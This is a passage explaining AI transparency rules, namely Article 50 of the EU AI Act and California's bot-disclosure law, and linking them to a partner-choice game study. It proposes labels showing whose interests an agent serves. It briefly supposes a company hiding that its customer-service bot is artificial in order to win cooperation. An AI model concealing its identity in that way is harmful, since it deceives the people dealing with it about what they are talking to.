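Jiang and colleagues point to Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act as part of a growing push for transparency. The article requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. The Act, adopted in 2024, set this duty to begin in August 2026. A company in the EU that hid its customer-service bot to win more cooperation would probably be breaking the law, even if its customers benefited.

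A Californian law in force since 2019 prohibits using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale or a vote. The law does not cover hiding that a bot is artificial for some other purpose, such as making friends.

Both laws are about telling people that they are dealing with a machine. But selectors in the partner-choice game began to prefer bots only after seeing, over repeated rounds, how much each kind of partner returned. A label that also showed whose interests the agent serves and how often it has kept its promises would give people much of that information before their first deal.
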